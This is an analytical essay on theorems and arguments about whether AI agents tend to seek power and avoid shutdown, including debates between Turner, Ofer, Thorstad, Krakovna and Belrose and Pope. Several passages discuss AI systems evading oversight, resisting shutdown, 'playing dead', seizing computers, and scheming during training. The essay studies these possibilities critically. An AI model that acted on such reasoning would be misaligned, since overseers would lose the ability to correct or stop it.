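The difficulty disappears if one of the options is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can prevent the outcomes it dislikes and secure the one it most prefers, so agents that are easy to please and agents that are hard to please both rank absolute power at least as high as any other option. No real agent will ever have absolute power, but the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes only slightly when the set of lotteries changes slightly.

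Whether an agent will try to get such power depends on its chance of success and on what it stands to lose. Suppose its ordinary prospects are worth 0.3, near-absolute power is worth 0.99, and a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. It will try if its chance of success is above about 30%. An agent whose ordinary prospects are worth 0.9 needs a chance of about 91%. Now suppose the world contains many powerful actors, so that even a successful bid for power only improves the first agent's prospects from 0.3 to 0.35. It then needs a chance of about 86%, and the other actors will be trying to make its chance much lower.

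Tarsney expects us to learn relatively little from instrumental convergence about agents in a world much like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power. Seeking power in such a world is risky and rules out some attractive things, such as a quiet private life. People who doubt that any AI system will have a good chance of overpowering everyone else can therefore accept all of Tarsney's propositions and still expect little power-seeking.

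An agent can have even absolute power in this sense without taking power away from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for. They all have absolute power over the pizza at once. Agents have reason to compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power would involve disempowering others.

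### Free information and endless games

Inclusion and interiority rarely hold exactly, but Tarsney defends them by comparing them to two other idealised results. I. J. Good's theorem from the 1960s states that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises it. The theorem is useful even though information is almost never entirely free. Game theorists also learn from infinitely repeated games, although no real game is repeated forever.

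Good's theorem assumes that information is free, but we can apply it to real cases by subtracting the information's cost. Suppose one of two boxes contains $10 and an agent wants only money. It expects $5 if it picks blindly and gets $10 if it looks first, so it will pay any amount under $5 to look. We can calculate this limit only because we know what the agent wants. When we ask whether an agent will seek power, we usually don't know what it wants, so we can't calculate how much it would give up to get power.

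Repeated games show that an idealisation can be close to reality in one respect and misleading in another. Suppose that two players each get 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, and that a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5. If each stops cooperating for good once the other has cheated, neither gains by cheating as long as the chance of another round is at least 1/2. But if both players know that there will be exactly 1,000 rounds, standard theory predicts that they will never cooperate. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to in the round before, and so on back to the start. A game with a moderate chance of ending after each round can resemble an endless game more closely than one that is certain to last 1,000 rounds.

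Tarsney's comparison is fair for options that almost satisfy the conditions. An upgrade that makes an agent better at nearly everything and slightly worse at one thing should still attract most agents, because small changes in the set of lotteries have small effects. The comparison is much less helpful when each option rules out much of what the other allows. This is the case with removing and boosting. Neither set of lotteries comes close to including the other, so we can't use a small correction to predict which option an agent will choose.

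### The direction and the size of an incentive

An incentive can have the same direction for every agent and still differ greatly in size. In the earlier example, an agent chooses between three equally likely outcomes and the power to raise the probability of one of them to 1/2. Getting that power might require the agent to risk ending up with its worst outcome. An agent with utilities 1, 0 and 0 values the two situations at 1/3 and 1/2, so it will accept a risk of up to 1/3. An agent with utilities 1, 1 and 0 values them at 2/3 and 3/4, so it will accept a risk of only up to 1/9. Interiority guarantees that both agents want the extra power if they can get it without risk. If getting it carries a risk of 20%, only the first agent will try.

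Tarsney leaves such quantities to later research. In one sense they hardly matter, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be enough to worry about. But Tarsney would most like to know how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would be bad for it. Answering that requires a well-supported distribution of goals and an estimate of how bad failure would be, and the propositions supply neither.

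In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to avoid relying on a distribution of goals. Clark considers an agent that needs time to achieve its goal and sees no benefit in human correction, either as information about the goal or as a way of catching its mistakes. If people intervene with probability v, and an intervention reduces how well the agent achieves its goal by L on average, the agent's expected loss is vL. Any such agent therefore does better with a lower v, other things being equal. Clark calls this claim nearly analytic once its conditions are stated. It gives the direction of the incentive for each goal that meets the conditions, so Gallow's doubts about how to sample desires don't affect it.

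But Clark concedes Gallow's point that we can't predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its strength. Suppose an agent's goal is worth 100 if nobody interferes and 20 if somebody does. If the chance of intervention is 20%, the agent expects to lose 16, and a scheme that halved the chance would be worth up to 8. If the chance is 1%, the same scheme is worth at most 0.4, and even a small risk that the overseers would notice it and respond harshly could outweigh that benefit. Clark draws the same conclusion about well-behaved agents, because people have little reason to interfere with them. These agents still have an incentive to evade oversight, but it is too weak to justify a response with serious downsides.

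Clark also tested whether AI models could work out the incentive to reduce the chance or impact of intervention. Clark gave eight frontier models the premises in neutral language, ten times each, and asked what followed. Six models derived the incentive in most of their answers. Some of the other answers hedged on the ground that the premises didn't settle the question. Clark notes that the test doesn't show what goals any deployed system has.

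Human oversight is also only one of many things that can interrupt a long project. Hardware failure lowers the expected value of almost any lasting goal, so almost any agent has some reason to keep spare parts. How many it keeps depends on how often the parts fail and what they cost.

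## Whether real environments have the structure the proofs need

The theorems that Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 apply only when one set of options contains an exact relabelled copy of another. Such a copy is easy to arrange in a diagram but much harder to find in an office or a power station. Turner wrote that most of the environments people think about seem to have the required symmetries. A critic who posts on internet forums as Ofer replied in 2021 that the paper didn't support this claim, and the two argued about it through a series of small examples.

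### What the proofs use

The swap argument behind the proofs works only if the environment meets several conditions. The copy of a set of options must match the original in probabilities as well as structure, because a swap changes which state gets which reward but not how likely the agent is to reach that state. The two sets must also be separate from each other and from the agent's remaining options, or the swap will also change the value of something else. The environment must be the same for a goal and its swapped version. And the list of states must be finite, or it makes no sense to say that at least half of an orbit favours one action.

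The assumptions of optimal choice and full observability only made the proofs easier, since the retargetability theorem does without them. The shutdown result's assumption of no discounting has been only partly relaxed. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER varies continuously with the discount factor, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER without discounting also does so for a patient enough agent. They leave a similar result for the probability that an action is optimal to future work.

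### A ghost that moves at random

In the paper's Pac-Man example, where most reward functions favour staying alive, the "game over" screen shows the final position of everything in the maze. Ofer asked what happens if a ghost moves at random. Dying at once still leads to one particular screen with certainty. In any longer game, the ghost's final position is random, so Pac-Man can't be certain of reaching any particular screen. Relabelling swaps screens but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it can't turn a certain outcome into an uncertain one. The larger set of options therefore contains no copy of the smaller one, and the corollary doesn't apply.

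In a miniature version of the game, Pac-Man can die now, or survive and finish with either a cherry or an apple. If it survives, the ghost ends up on the left or the right with equal probability, and the final screen shows which. There are therefore five possible final screens, one for dying and two for each fruit. Suppose their rewards are 10, 9, 7, 0 and −100 in some order, and the agent doesn't discount future rewards. Dying is worth the reward of its one screen, and each fruit is worth the average of its two. If dying is worth 10 or 9, it beats both fruits. If dying is worth 7, a fruit is better only when its two screens have the 10 and the 9, which happens in a third of the 24 arrangements. If dying is worth 0 or −100, one of the fruits is always better. Dying is therefore best in 24 + 24 + 16 = 64 of the 120 arrangements.

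So randomness can reverse the conclusion as well as block the proof. Gallow's bias towards actions that leave less to chance has the same source. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* doesn't settle this case either, because none of Tarsney's four relations holds between dying and surviving here.

Turner's general answer to such examples is that the theorems state sufficient conditions, not necessary ones. Where the copy is missing, most goals may still favour survival, even though the proof doesn't show it. This is a fair reply, and a slightly larger game supports it. With three fruits instead of two there is still no copy, but dying can't be best in more than 16 of every 35 arrangements, or about 46%, whatever the seven rewards are. The result depends heavily on the amount of randomness, though. If the ghost has ten equally likely final positions instead of two, the game needs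 more than 600 fruits before we can be sure that no orbit has a majority for dying. With fewer, dying can be best in most arrangements when the rewards are so unequal that a fruit is only about as good as the worst of its ten screens.

Whether real environments resemble the forgiving game or the harsh one depends partly on the agent. An agent with what Tarsney calls near-absolute power could largely control where the ghost ended up, and its options would come close to containing an exact copy. An agent whose results depend on markets, weather and other people's decisions could not do this. Ofer asked Turner for an example of an environment where every transition involves randomness and the paper's main claim applies, but the published exchange contains none.

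### The one-way street

Ofer's other main example is a row of five states. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next, but it can never go back. The last state is equivalent to shutdown. The table shows what happens without discounting if the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

| Position of the car | Resting places still open | Share of goals for which moving on is best | POWER here | POWER one place further on |
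|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 (shutdown) | 1 | – | 1/2 | – |

Moving on always reduces POWER, yet it is the best choice for most goals from each of the first three positions. The car's present position is only one of several places where it could stop, so the best one is usually further along.

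Ofer asked which condition of the theorem this street violates. Turner answered that the two sets of options overlap, because a car that stays can still stop at any of five places and a car that moves can still stop at four of the same five. The theorem about destinations predicts a choice only where the road forks and each branch leads to a separate set of destinations. Turner agreed that the paper hadn't stated this principle and should. Turner also pointed out that, for the street as a whole, the theory correctly predicts that most goals lead the car to stop before the last state. Under the uniform distribution, the last state is the best destination for only one goal in five.

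Both of them are right about the street, but the example limits how far the theorems apply to ordinary work. Someone who writes a report or builds a bridge gives up options at nearly every step, as the car does, by moving towards one of the outcomes that were possible before. The theorems don't predict that an AI system doing such work will try to keep its options open along the way. Their prediction about shutdown is more reliable, because a system that has been switched off for good shares no later outcomes with one that is still running. Turner gave this as the reason the paper concentrates on survival.

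Reversible actions cause a similar difficulty. If a robot can step left and then come back, it can still reach everything on the right, so the outcomes available after stepping left overlap with those available after stepping right. As Ofer noted, the theorem comparing actions then doesn't apply. The shutdown corollary, however, doesn't require the robot's other moves to be irreversible.

Loops can also make the theorem's condition fail, since a copy has to match how much time the agent spends in each state. Suppose one action commits a robot to patrolling three rooms forever, and another lets it choose any of 100 places to rest. No resting place is a copy of the patrol, because the patrol splits the robot's time equally among three rooms. Yet the patrol can be best in at most 3 of every 103 arrangements of the rewards, because one of its rooms would need the highest reward of all. The theorem's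 conclusion therefore holds by a wide margin even though its condition fails.

Ofer's broader complaint was that readers had to work through about 19 definitions without getting a simple description of the environments the main claim applies to, or a reason to care about them. Turner compared this to asking someone who already uses a hammer why they had bought it. In Turner's experience, the theorems could handle nearly every new environment that came to mind. That is some evidence that the theory is useful for thinking about small environments, but Turner both developed the theory and chose the examples, most of which were games and grids.

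The two also disagreed about a room with a vase in it. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, since a robot can always break an intact vase later but can't restore a broken one. Ofer objected that every goal favouring an intact vase has a counterpart favouring a broken one, obtained by swapping the rewards of matching states. Turner replied that the claim was only about breaking it immediately, and that whether agents break it eventually may depend on the "granularity and balance of final states". This concession is important because a vase can be broken in many more ways than it can be intact. If the states record where the pieces are, and there are nine arrangements of pieces for each intact vase, then a patient agent that cares only about the final state will end up with a broken vase under nine goals in ten.

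### How finely to divide the world

Several people told Turner that the theorems depend on how the modeller chooses to describe the world. In Pac-Man, the modeller treats immediate death as one state, but someone could say that it is really "5 googolplex" states that look the same to us. Most goals would then favour dying, because nearly all the outcomes would be deaths.

Turner once accepted this objection but later rejected it. Anyone who builds an agent has to decide how to encode its observations and actions. Those encodings and the environment's dynamics together determine the MDP. If the agent observes Pac-Man screens, the MDP has one state for each distinguishable screen, so the claim about 5 googolplex states is false. A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. An agent would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits of memory to tell that many states apart, and the observable universe contains only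 about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

This settles the extreme case, but another commenter replied that it only moves the choice elsewhere. A designer could encode the whole game as three states: the start, death, and living happily ever after. Survival would then offer no more options than death. Turner answered that nobody had claimed there was a single correct encoding. To make a prediction, we need to know how the environment behaves, which encodings developers are likely to use, and which reward functions they are likely to use with each encoding, but once we know these, nothing about the prediction is subjective.

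That is right, but it makes the prediction depend on engineering details that have little to do with how dangerous a system is. In the miniature Pac-Man game with a random ghost, dying is best in 64 of 120 arrangements of one set of rewards. If the designer removes the ghost's position from the final screen, each fruit always leads to the same state, and dying is best in only 2 of 6 arrangements of any three different rewards. The maze, the ghost and the possible moves are the same in both versions.

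### The chatbot with a perfect record

Ofer's more realistic example is a sales chatbot. Its state is all the text that it and the customer have written so far, including any messages it sends after the customer has closed the window. Different sequences of messages always lead to different states, and the chatbot always has the same number of possible next messages. If the customer's replies don't disturb this pattern, the future is a tree that branches in the same way from every state. If rewards are also drawn independently from one distribution, all states have equal POWER, and no message is more likely than another to be optimal.

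Turner agreed, and saw no problem for the theory. The chatbot in this model can't gain or lose the ability to write text, so it has no power to seek. Ofer then changed the example so that the state gives the position of every atom in an Earth-like world, where the chatbot's messages appear as if by magic. The chatbot might find a message that takes over the customer's computer, then most other computers, so that nobody could interfere with its sales. This looks like a clear case of instrumental convergence. But if the positions of the atoms always reveal which messages the chatbot has sent, the tree still branches the same way everywhere and POWER is still equal.

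Ofer pointed out that adding a log of the agent's actions can do this to any environment. In the hub example, suppose the agent presses one of three buttons after its opening move. At the hub, the buttons lead to A, B and C. In the off state they do nothing, but the log records which one the agent pressed. There are now six final states, three of which are versions of the off state, so shutdown is best for half of all goals instead of a quarter. It seems absurd that a harmless record should change this proportion.

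Turner accepted the calculation and defended the result. If goals can depend on the log, it is easy to write a goal that rewards any given sequence of button presses for its own sake, and most such goals give the agent no reason to avoid shutdown. Turner added that such a log is unnatural, because it keeps recording choices after the agent has been destroyed. More importantly, the goals people would give an agent are much more structured. They mostly ignore the log, and goals that ignore it still favour the hub three times out of four. Ofer also thought that simpler goals should count for more, and proposed weighting each goal by how likely we are to encounter an AI system pursuing it.

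Both sides agree that a plain count of goals over complete histories shows no tendency to seek power, and that the tendency would probably reappear under a more realistic distribution of goals. But the physical situation is the same with and without the log. The tendency comes from assuming that goals ignore certain differences between states, and evidence about the environment's structure cannot establish that assumption.

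### Dreamland

Turner could answer the googolplex suggestion by pointing out that the extra states don't exist. Thorstad describes a case in which someone builds them. In the Dreamland Problem, designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave the network. Each state corresponds to something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem that seemed to show agents avoid shutdown then implies that an agent would enter Dreamland under most goals. In the hub example, a patient agent with a Dreamland of 97 states and only three other places to end up would enter it under 97 of every 100 goals.

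Thorstad thinks this presents defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the threat isn't durable, because developers could remove it by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are all much the same and value them similarly, but then they give up the way of counting that led to the conclusion about shutdown.

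Even if the defender accepts that most agents would enter Dreamland, it is still a poor safety measure, because developers want agents that do some work. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) makes this point about agents that try to shut themselves down, which are fairly safe but not very useful. Developers would discard agents that entered Dreamland and keep those that cared about something outside it. An agent rewarded for delivering parcels gets no reward in any dream state, so it will stay out however many there are. The threat may therefore be more durable than Thorstad allows. But this defence relies on which goals developers select, which implies that counting goals was a bad guide to what deployed agents would do. A defender who makes this argument can't then use the same count to predict that deployed agents will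 resist shutdown.

The defender's other response, to count something other than states, is more promising. In part of *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, the reward depends only on which items the player of *Montezuma's Revenge* holds at the end. If the game also had a sealed cellar with a million different views of its walls and no items, most goals that assign rewards to individual screens would send the player there. But goals that assign positive weights to keys, swords, torches and amulets would never do so, as long as the player could get at least one item elsewhere. Counting by features treats the million views as one outcome, as a sensible agent surely would.

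This preserves the general method but not the original result, since the guarantee for four weights is much weaker and the modeller now has to justify the choice of features. If a million dream states can be treated as one outcome, so can the thousands of Pac-Man screens that made survival look attractive. To decide which differences between states to count, we need to know which ones an agent's goals depend on. Thorstad's dilemma is sound in this weaker form: we can't infer that agents will avoid shutdown merely from a model's representing shutdown as a single state.

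### Whether a near match would be enough

No real environment will contain exact copies, so a useful theorem would have to hold despite small differences. Turner and colleagues left "almost similar" sets of options for future work, and nobody has yet proved an approximate version of their theorem.

Gunter and colleagues proved a result of this kind for the opposite claim. They measure the distance between two environments by comparing their states. Two states are close if they give similar rewards and lead, with similar probabilities, to states that are themselves close. Suppose every policy within ε of optimal in one MDP shuts down after at most N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down after at most N + 1 steps on average, provided no other state closely resembles shutdown.

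The proviso is essential. A new environment could replace the off state with one where the agent lies idle but has a tiny chance of escaping at each step. By the same measure, this environment is almost identical to the old one, yet none of its nearly optimal policies ever shuts down, because "playing dead" is worth slightly more. Digital organisms in computational evolution experiments have behaved similarly. The differences that the theorem tolerates may also be extremely small, and an environment counts as safe even if the agent has only a one-in-a-million chance of shutting down at each step and would otherwise run forever.

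This measure of distance can handle a state that splits into two similar ones, but only for a known reward function. It doesn't solve the problem of description for a count of goals, because two halves of a state are close only if they have similar rewards, and an orbit contains many reward functions that give one half a high reward and the other a low one.

The miniature Pac-Man game shows how general an approximate power-seeking theorem could be. Suppose the ghost ends up on the left 99% of the time. If the five rewards are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in some order, survival is best in 80 of the 120 arrangements, just as it would be with a predictable ghost. If instead the best reward is −1 and each of the others is a thousand times worse than the one before, a 1% chance of the next worse outcome outweighs everything else, and dying is again best in 64 of the 120. As long as the ghost is at all unpredictable,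 some set of rewards has this effect.

An approximate theorem therefore couldn't cover every orbit the way the exact theorem does. It would have to limit how unequal the rewards can be, relative to the size of the mismatch. Such a theorem may well be provable, and it would be good enough for many purposes. But it wouldn't hold for all goals, so anyone who used it would have to argue that the goals of real systems stay within the limit.

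### Where the proof stops making sense

Some features of the world are harder to treat as small errors, such as the possibility that the environment may change in response to the agent. If people treat an agent differently once they learn its goal, the agent faces different transition probabilities and options under that goal than under its swapped partner, so we can't infer the value of an option under one goal from the value of its copy under the other. A change that follows a timetable is easier to handle, because a modeller can include the date in the state. Gunter and colleagues similarly treat an agent that learns as one with a fixed policy by including its memory in the state. But each repair adds states, and the enlarged environment must also meet the copy condition.

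An agent that invents new technology may also have options that grow without limit. Pairing goals then no longer shows that a majority favour one side. Suppose each side has infinitely many outcomes and each goal values exactly one of them. We can match every goal on the left with two on the right, or the reverse, so the same method would give either side a two-to-one majority. POWER also stops distinguishing such states, because with n equally available resting places and uniformly distributed rewards it is n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows. Dividing a continuous world into a finite grid lets us count options again, but a finer grid in one region gives that region more options. A theorem for this case would need a way to weigh goals as well as pair them.

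The proofs also place the agent outside its environment, so that its goal can change while everything else stays the same. A real system runs on hardware that people can damage, and they can also copy or retrain the system. Ofer asked what the transition probabilities are supposed to be when the computer running the agent is down, and Turner agreed that this complicates matters. Permanent shutdown can reasonably be treated as a state the agent can't leave, but this doesn't cover partial changes, such as an update that leaves the system running with different goals. If the goal is stored in the hardware, swapping rewards also changes the physical state of the world, so there is no fixed set of options that both goals share. Copying is also hard to model, because switching off one copy may not end the agent.

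The table lists the conditions in the proofs that would also have to hold in a real environment. Its last column combines published results with inferences from the small examples.

| Feature | Role in the proof | Real counterpart | Would an approximate fit be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact relabelled copy of the smaller set of options | Gives each goal that favours the smaller set a partner that favours the larger | Similar rooms, tools or sites, blurred by chance | Only if rewards are not too unequal; no approximate version proved |
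| Separate sets of outcomes | Stops the swap from changing the value of other options | Irreversible forks, such as permanent shutdown | Not where overlap is large, as on the one-way street; no approximate version proved |
| Shutdown as one inescapable state | Makes shutdown a single outcome against many | Being switched off, sometimes with a later restart or retraining | Not in general; a small chance of escape can change the best policy completely |
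| A given list of states that rewards can tell apart | Fixes what the proof counts | The differences that a system's goals depend on | No; splitting one state changes the count, however similar the parts |
| No discounting, in the shutdown result | Makes only the long-run outcome matter | A very patient agent | Yes for strict comparisons of POWER; left open for the probability that an action is optimal |
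| Fixed dynamics | Lets a goal and its partner face the same options | Institutions and people who react to the system | Perhaps for slow or scheduled changes; no approximate version proved |
| Finitely many states | Gives "at least half of each orbit" a meaning | Continuous space and new technology | Only with a justified grid or weighting of goals; no such version proved |
| Agent outside the environment | Lets the goal change while the options stay the same | Hardware that people can alter, copy or retrain | Perhaps if permanent shutdown is the only interference; no approximate version proved |
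| Optimal choice and full observability | Simplify the original proofs | Learned behaviour and partial information | Neither is necessary if the procedure is retargetable |

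## Whether a count of possible goals says anything about trained agents

Even in an environment that meets every condition of the proofs, the theorems give only the number of goals that favour an option. In the hub example, the agent avoids the off switch under 18 of the 24 arrangements of rewards. If training were equally likely to produce any of the 24, an agent would have a 75% chance of avoiding shutdown. But if training had a 90% chance of producing one of the six arrangements that favour shutdown, only 10% of agents would avoid it, even though the count would be the same.

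In this case, each goal that favours shutdown is 27 times as likely as each goal that doesn't. The example is an instance of a general limit. Suppose that a theorem matches every goal favouring shutdown with n goals of its own that don't, and that training never makes a goal favouring shutdown more than w times as likely as any goal matched with it. Ties aside, the agent then avoids shutdown with probability at least

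n/(n + w).

With n = 3, this is 75% when w is 1, 50% when w is 3, and 10% when w is 27. The theorems give n, but determining w requires facts about training.

The theorems of Turner and colleagues also cover distributions over goals, but this doesn't solve the problem. Relabelling the four outcomes turns the lopsided distribution above into three others, in which A, B or C is usually the best outcome. Those three of the four distributions in this orbit favour the hub. But if training produces the original distribution, the other three don't describe any agents that have been trained.

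### Values that could easily have been different

An agent acts only on the values it has, so Thorstad suggests that anyone who cites permutations of those values must mean that the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. On this reading, an agent that accepts shutdown has such values by luck, and if developers trained many agents in slightly different ways, many of them would resist shutdown.

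Thorstad's counterexample is a person who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who thinks robbery is mildly good and helping is terrible. It isn't plausible that this person could easily have been like that, though a few people may be. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 permutations of the values, and a crime has the highest value in 18 of them, the same proportion as in the hub example. But the number of crimes available to a decent person has very little to do with whether they will commit one.

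The theorems also don't account for what designers do, so a goal that developers worked hard to prevent counts as much as the goal they wanted. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent agent with an imperfect capacity for moral learning and imperfect training data could still reliably conclude that switching itself off would be better than disempowering humanity.

The example of the old lady is persuasive partly because we know a lot about how people acquire their values, but we know much less about how AI systems do. All the alternatives in that example are also crimes, whereas the outcomes A, B and C in the hub example could just as well be sorting the post, cleaning the floor and answering the phone. Developers train systems to do jobs like these and, as with Dreamland, would discard any that preferred being off. This selection could make goals that favour shutdown less common than the count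 suggests. Thorstad's objection removes the reason for believing the figure of 75%, but doesn't by itself give us a reason to believe a lower one.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar had already tried to bring training into the theorems. They divide an environment's states into those the agent visits during training and those it doesn't. A reward function belongs to the training-compatible goal set if, in every visited state, the trained agent's action is the best one under that function.

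Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end were both goals that fit everything the agent did in training. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation even though it received correct feedback in training.

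Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a single reward function, which training picks uniformly at random from the compatible set. The agent then enters a new situation in which one action is certain to shut it down. It has never visited the shutdown state before, and it can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training. No reward is negative. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can keep returning to some other states.

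The proof again swaps rewards. Suppose that shutdown is the best choice under some compatible goal, which gives it reward r. Suppose also that the agent can keep returning to another state with reward q, and let V be the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits discounted. If the agent is patient enough, V is greater than 1. Since shutdown is best, r is at least Vq, so r is greater than q. Swapping the two rewards makes returning to the other state worth at least Vr and shutdown worth only q, so the agent avoids shutdown. The new goal still fits the training because the agent visited neither state during training.

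If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, ignoring ties. As the agent becomes more patient, more states meet the condition on V and the majority grows.

The paper's title takes the terms "probable" and "predictive" from the AI researcher Rohin Shah. A claim about a system's objective is probable if there is a good argument that the systems we build will have that objective. It is predictive if it lets us foresee important parts of what a system will do in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar aim to show that incentives to seek power can be both.

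The assumptions about rewards matter a great deal. Suppose the agent can choose between shutdown and three rooms where it can stay forever, with γ = 0.9. The table shows how many of the 24 arrangements make shutdown the best choice.

| Rewards of the four outcomes | If shutdown pays at every later step | If shutdown pays once |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 0 |
| −1, −2, −3, −4 | 6 | 24 |

When shutdown gives a reward only once, no positive reward on this list is high enough to make it better than a room that gives a reward forever. When the rewards are negative, one last penalty is better than an endless series of them, so every arrangement favours shutdown. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change what the agent does in the 2021 model, but here it can completely reverse the result. Nobody has shown that the goals of trained systems have a natural zero, or that continued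 operation would be above it.

The argument that the swapped goal remains compatible with training also has a gap. The paper assumes that the agent can't return from the new situation to its training states, but the proof also needs something like the reverse, that the agent couldn't have left its training route for the new situation. If it could have, a goal that gives a huge reward to some state there would have made leaving the better choice, so the agent's behaviour in training would already rule that goal out.

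The most important assumption is the uniform draw. The proof only needs training to be equally likely to produce two compatible goals that differ by a swap between unvisited states. This sets w at 1 in the limit above, which means that nothing the agent learned in training makes it more likely to value one unvisited state than another. But machine learning is useful largely because networks treat similar things in similar ways, and a coin in a new level looks much like a coin in an old one.

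### The mouse and the cheese

Turner made this objection in an online exchange with Krakovna, using the example of a network that controls a mouse in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 region at the top right, and the network got a reward only when the mouse reached the cheese. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

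A goal compatible with training can reward anything in a new maze. It might, for instance, reward only the bottom-left square. Turner pointed out that the vast majority of compatible goals would not reliably lead the mouse to the cheese or the corner, so anyone who expected the network to learn a random one would have assigned very little probability to what it did.

This prediction can fail badly. Suppose each new maze has 625 squares and a random goal is equally likely to favour any of them. The favourite is then either the cheese or one of the 25 squares in the corner about 4% of the time. The probability that this happens in ten mazes out of ten is less than one in ten trillion.

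Before seeing how the network behaved in new mazes, Turner recorded a prediction that it would develop motivations related to whatever had obviously correlated with reward in training, so it would tend to go to the top right and look harder for cheese once there. Another participant replied that the network might still be acting optimally for some compatible reward function. Turner accepted that one can nearly always find such a function afterwards, but said that this did not help predict what the network would do.

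Krakovna agreed that the compatible set doesn't predict how a network will generalise. She claimed that we can still predict a tendency to seek power even when we can't predict the goal, just as someone rolling a die can't say which number will come up but can be fairly confident it won't be a six. She added that motivations of the kind Turner described should also lead to some power-seeking, since power accompanies many kinds of reward. Turner granted that power-seeking was predictive given her assumptions, but the maze made those assumptions less probable and so weakened the argument that real agents would seek power.

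Krakovna's distinction is sound, but it doesn't justify treating n/(n + 1) as a probability for trained agents. We can be five-sixths confident that a die won't land on six only if we think the die is fair, and the maze is evidence that training favors some goals over others. This bias could make the true probability higher than n/(n + 1) or much lower, and we have to study the bias to find out which. Her point that power goes along with reward is a claim about this bias. It may well be right, but it is an informal argument that doesn't use the theorem.

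### The argument from overfitting

A year later, Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attacked a different argument of the same form. Carlsmith had argued that training might produce schemers, AI systems that behave well in training in order to pursue other aims later. He reasoned that a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to get high reward, whereas almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer to behave well. He concluded that there are "more" schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one.

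Belrose and Pope respond that the same kind of counting would lead us to expect trained networks to memorise their training data, when in fact they usually generalise. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that merely memorises can give any output on other inputs, so there are more networks that memorise.

One of their examples is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums. Researchers trained the network on only 992 problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right is about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561, because each of the other 99,999,008 problems could have any of the 19,999 answers. A function picked at random from these has one chance in 19,999 of getting any particular new problem right. The share that get more than half of the new problems right is too small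 for standard high-precision software to compute. The network nevertheless learned to solve problems it hadn't seen.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found such functions by deliberately training networks to do badly on new data. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance elsewhere, and their weights were often close to those of networks that generalise well. Ordinary training passes through a region full of these bad solutions and still finds a good one. Counting functions also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions, but they usually generalise better.

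The example shows how large w can be. When the network learned to add, its bias towards functions that generalise was vastly greater than a million to one, so bias in training could outweigh even a theorem's majority of that size. The parody applies especially to Krakovna and Kramar's uniform draw, since the draw makes every way of filling in the unvisited states equally likely.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which says that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. But the resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. A 2026 forum post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, illustrates this with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the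 circle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle.

One reader of the post objected that almost any way of dividing the possibilities would give friendly goals a tiny share, unless it had a lot of specific information built in. The post's author replied that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, but evolution has produced legs again and again because they are useful. The author still thinks that a count provides some evidence, but less the further it is from how developers actually train AI systems. This position is more cautious and more defensible than Belrose and Pope's.

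Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously may be 0.1% or less. Their parody doesn't support such a low figure, because discrediting one argument for scheming leaves the probability at whatever our other evidence supports. As one commenter observed, a capable schemer would also give the right answers during training, whatever its goal. A network that memorises fails on the first new problem, but a schemer might pass every test we gave it. Generalisation in arithmetic is therefore weak evidence about how often a capable system would scheme.

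### Turner's change of mind

By then, Turner had stopped relying on the power-seeking theorems. In the exchange with Krakovna, Turner regretted spending thousands of hours on them and admitted to sometimes fantasising about retracting one or both papers. In a March 2024 essay prompted by a draft of Belrose and Pope's, Turner called the two papers irrelevant counting arguments and wrote that one can't infer that training will probably produce a network with some property just because most possible networks have it.

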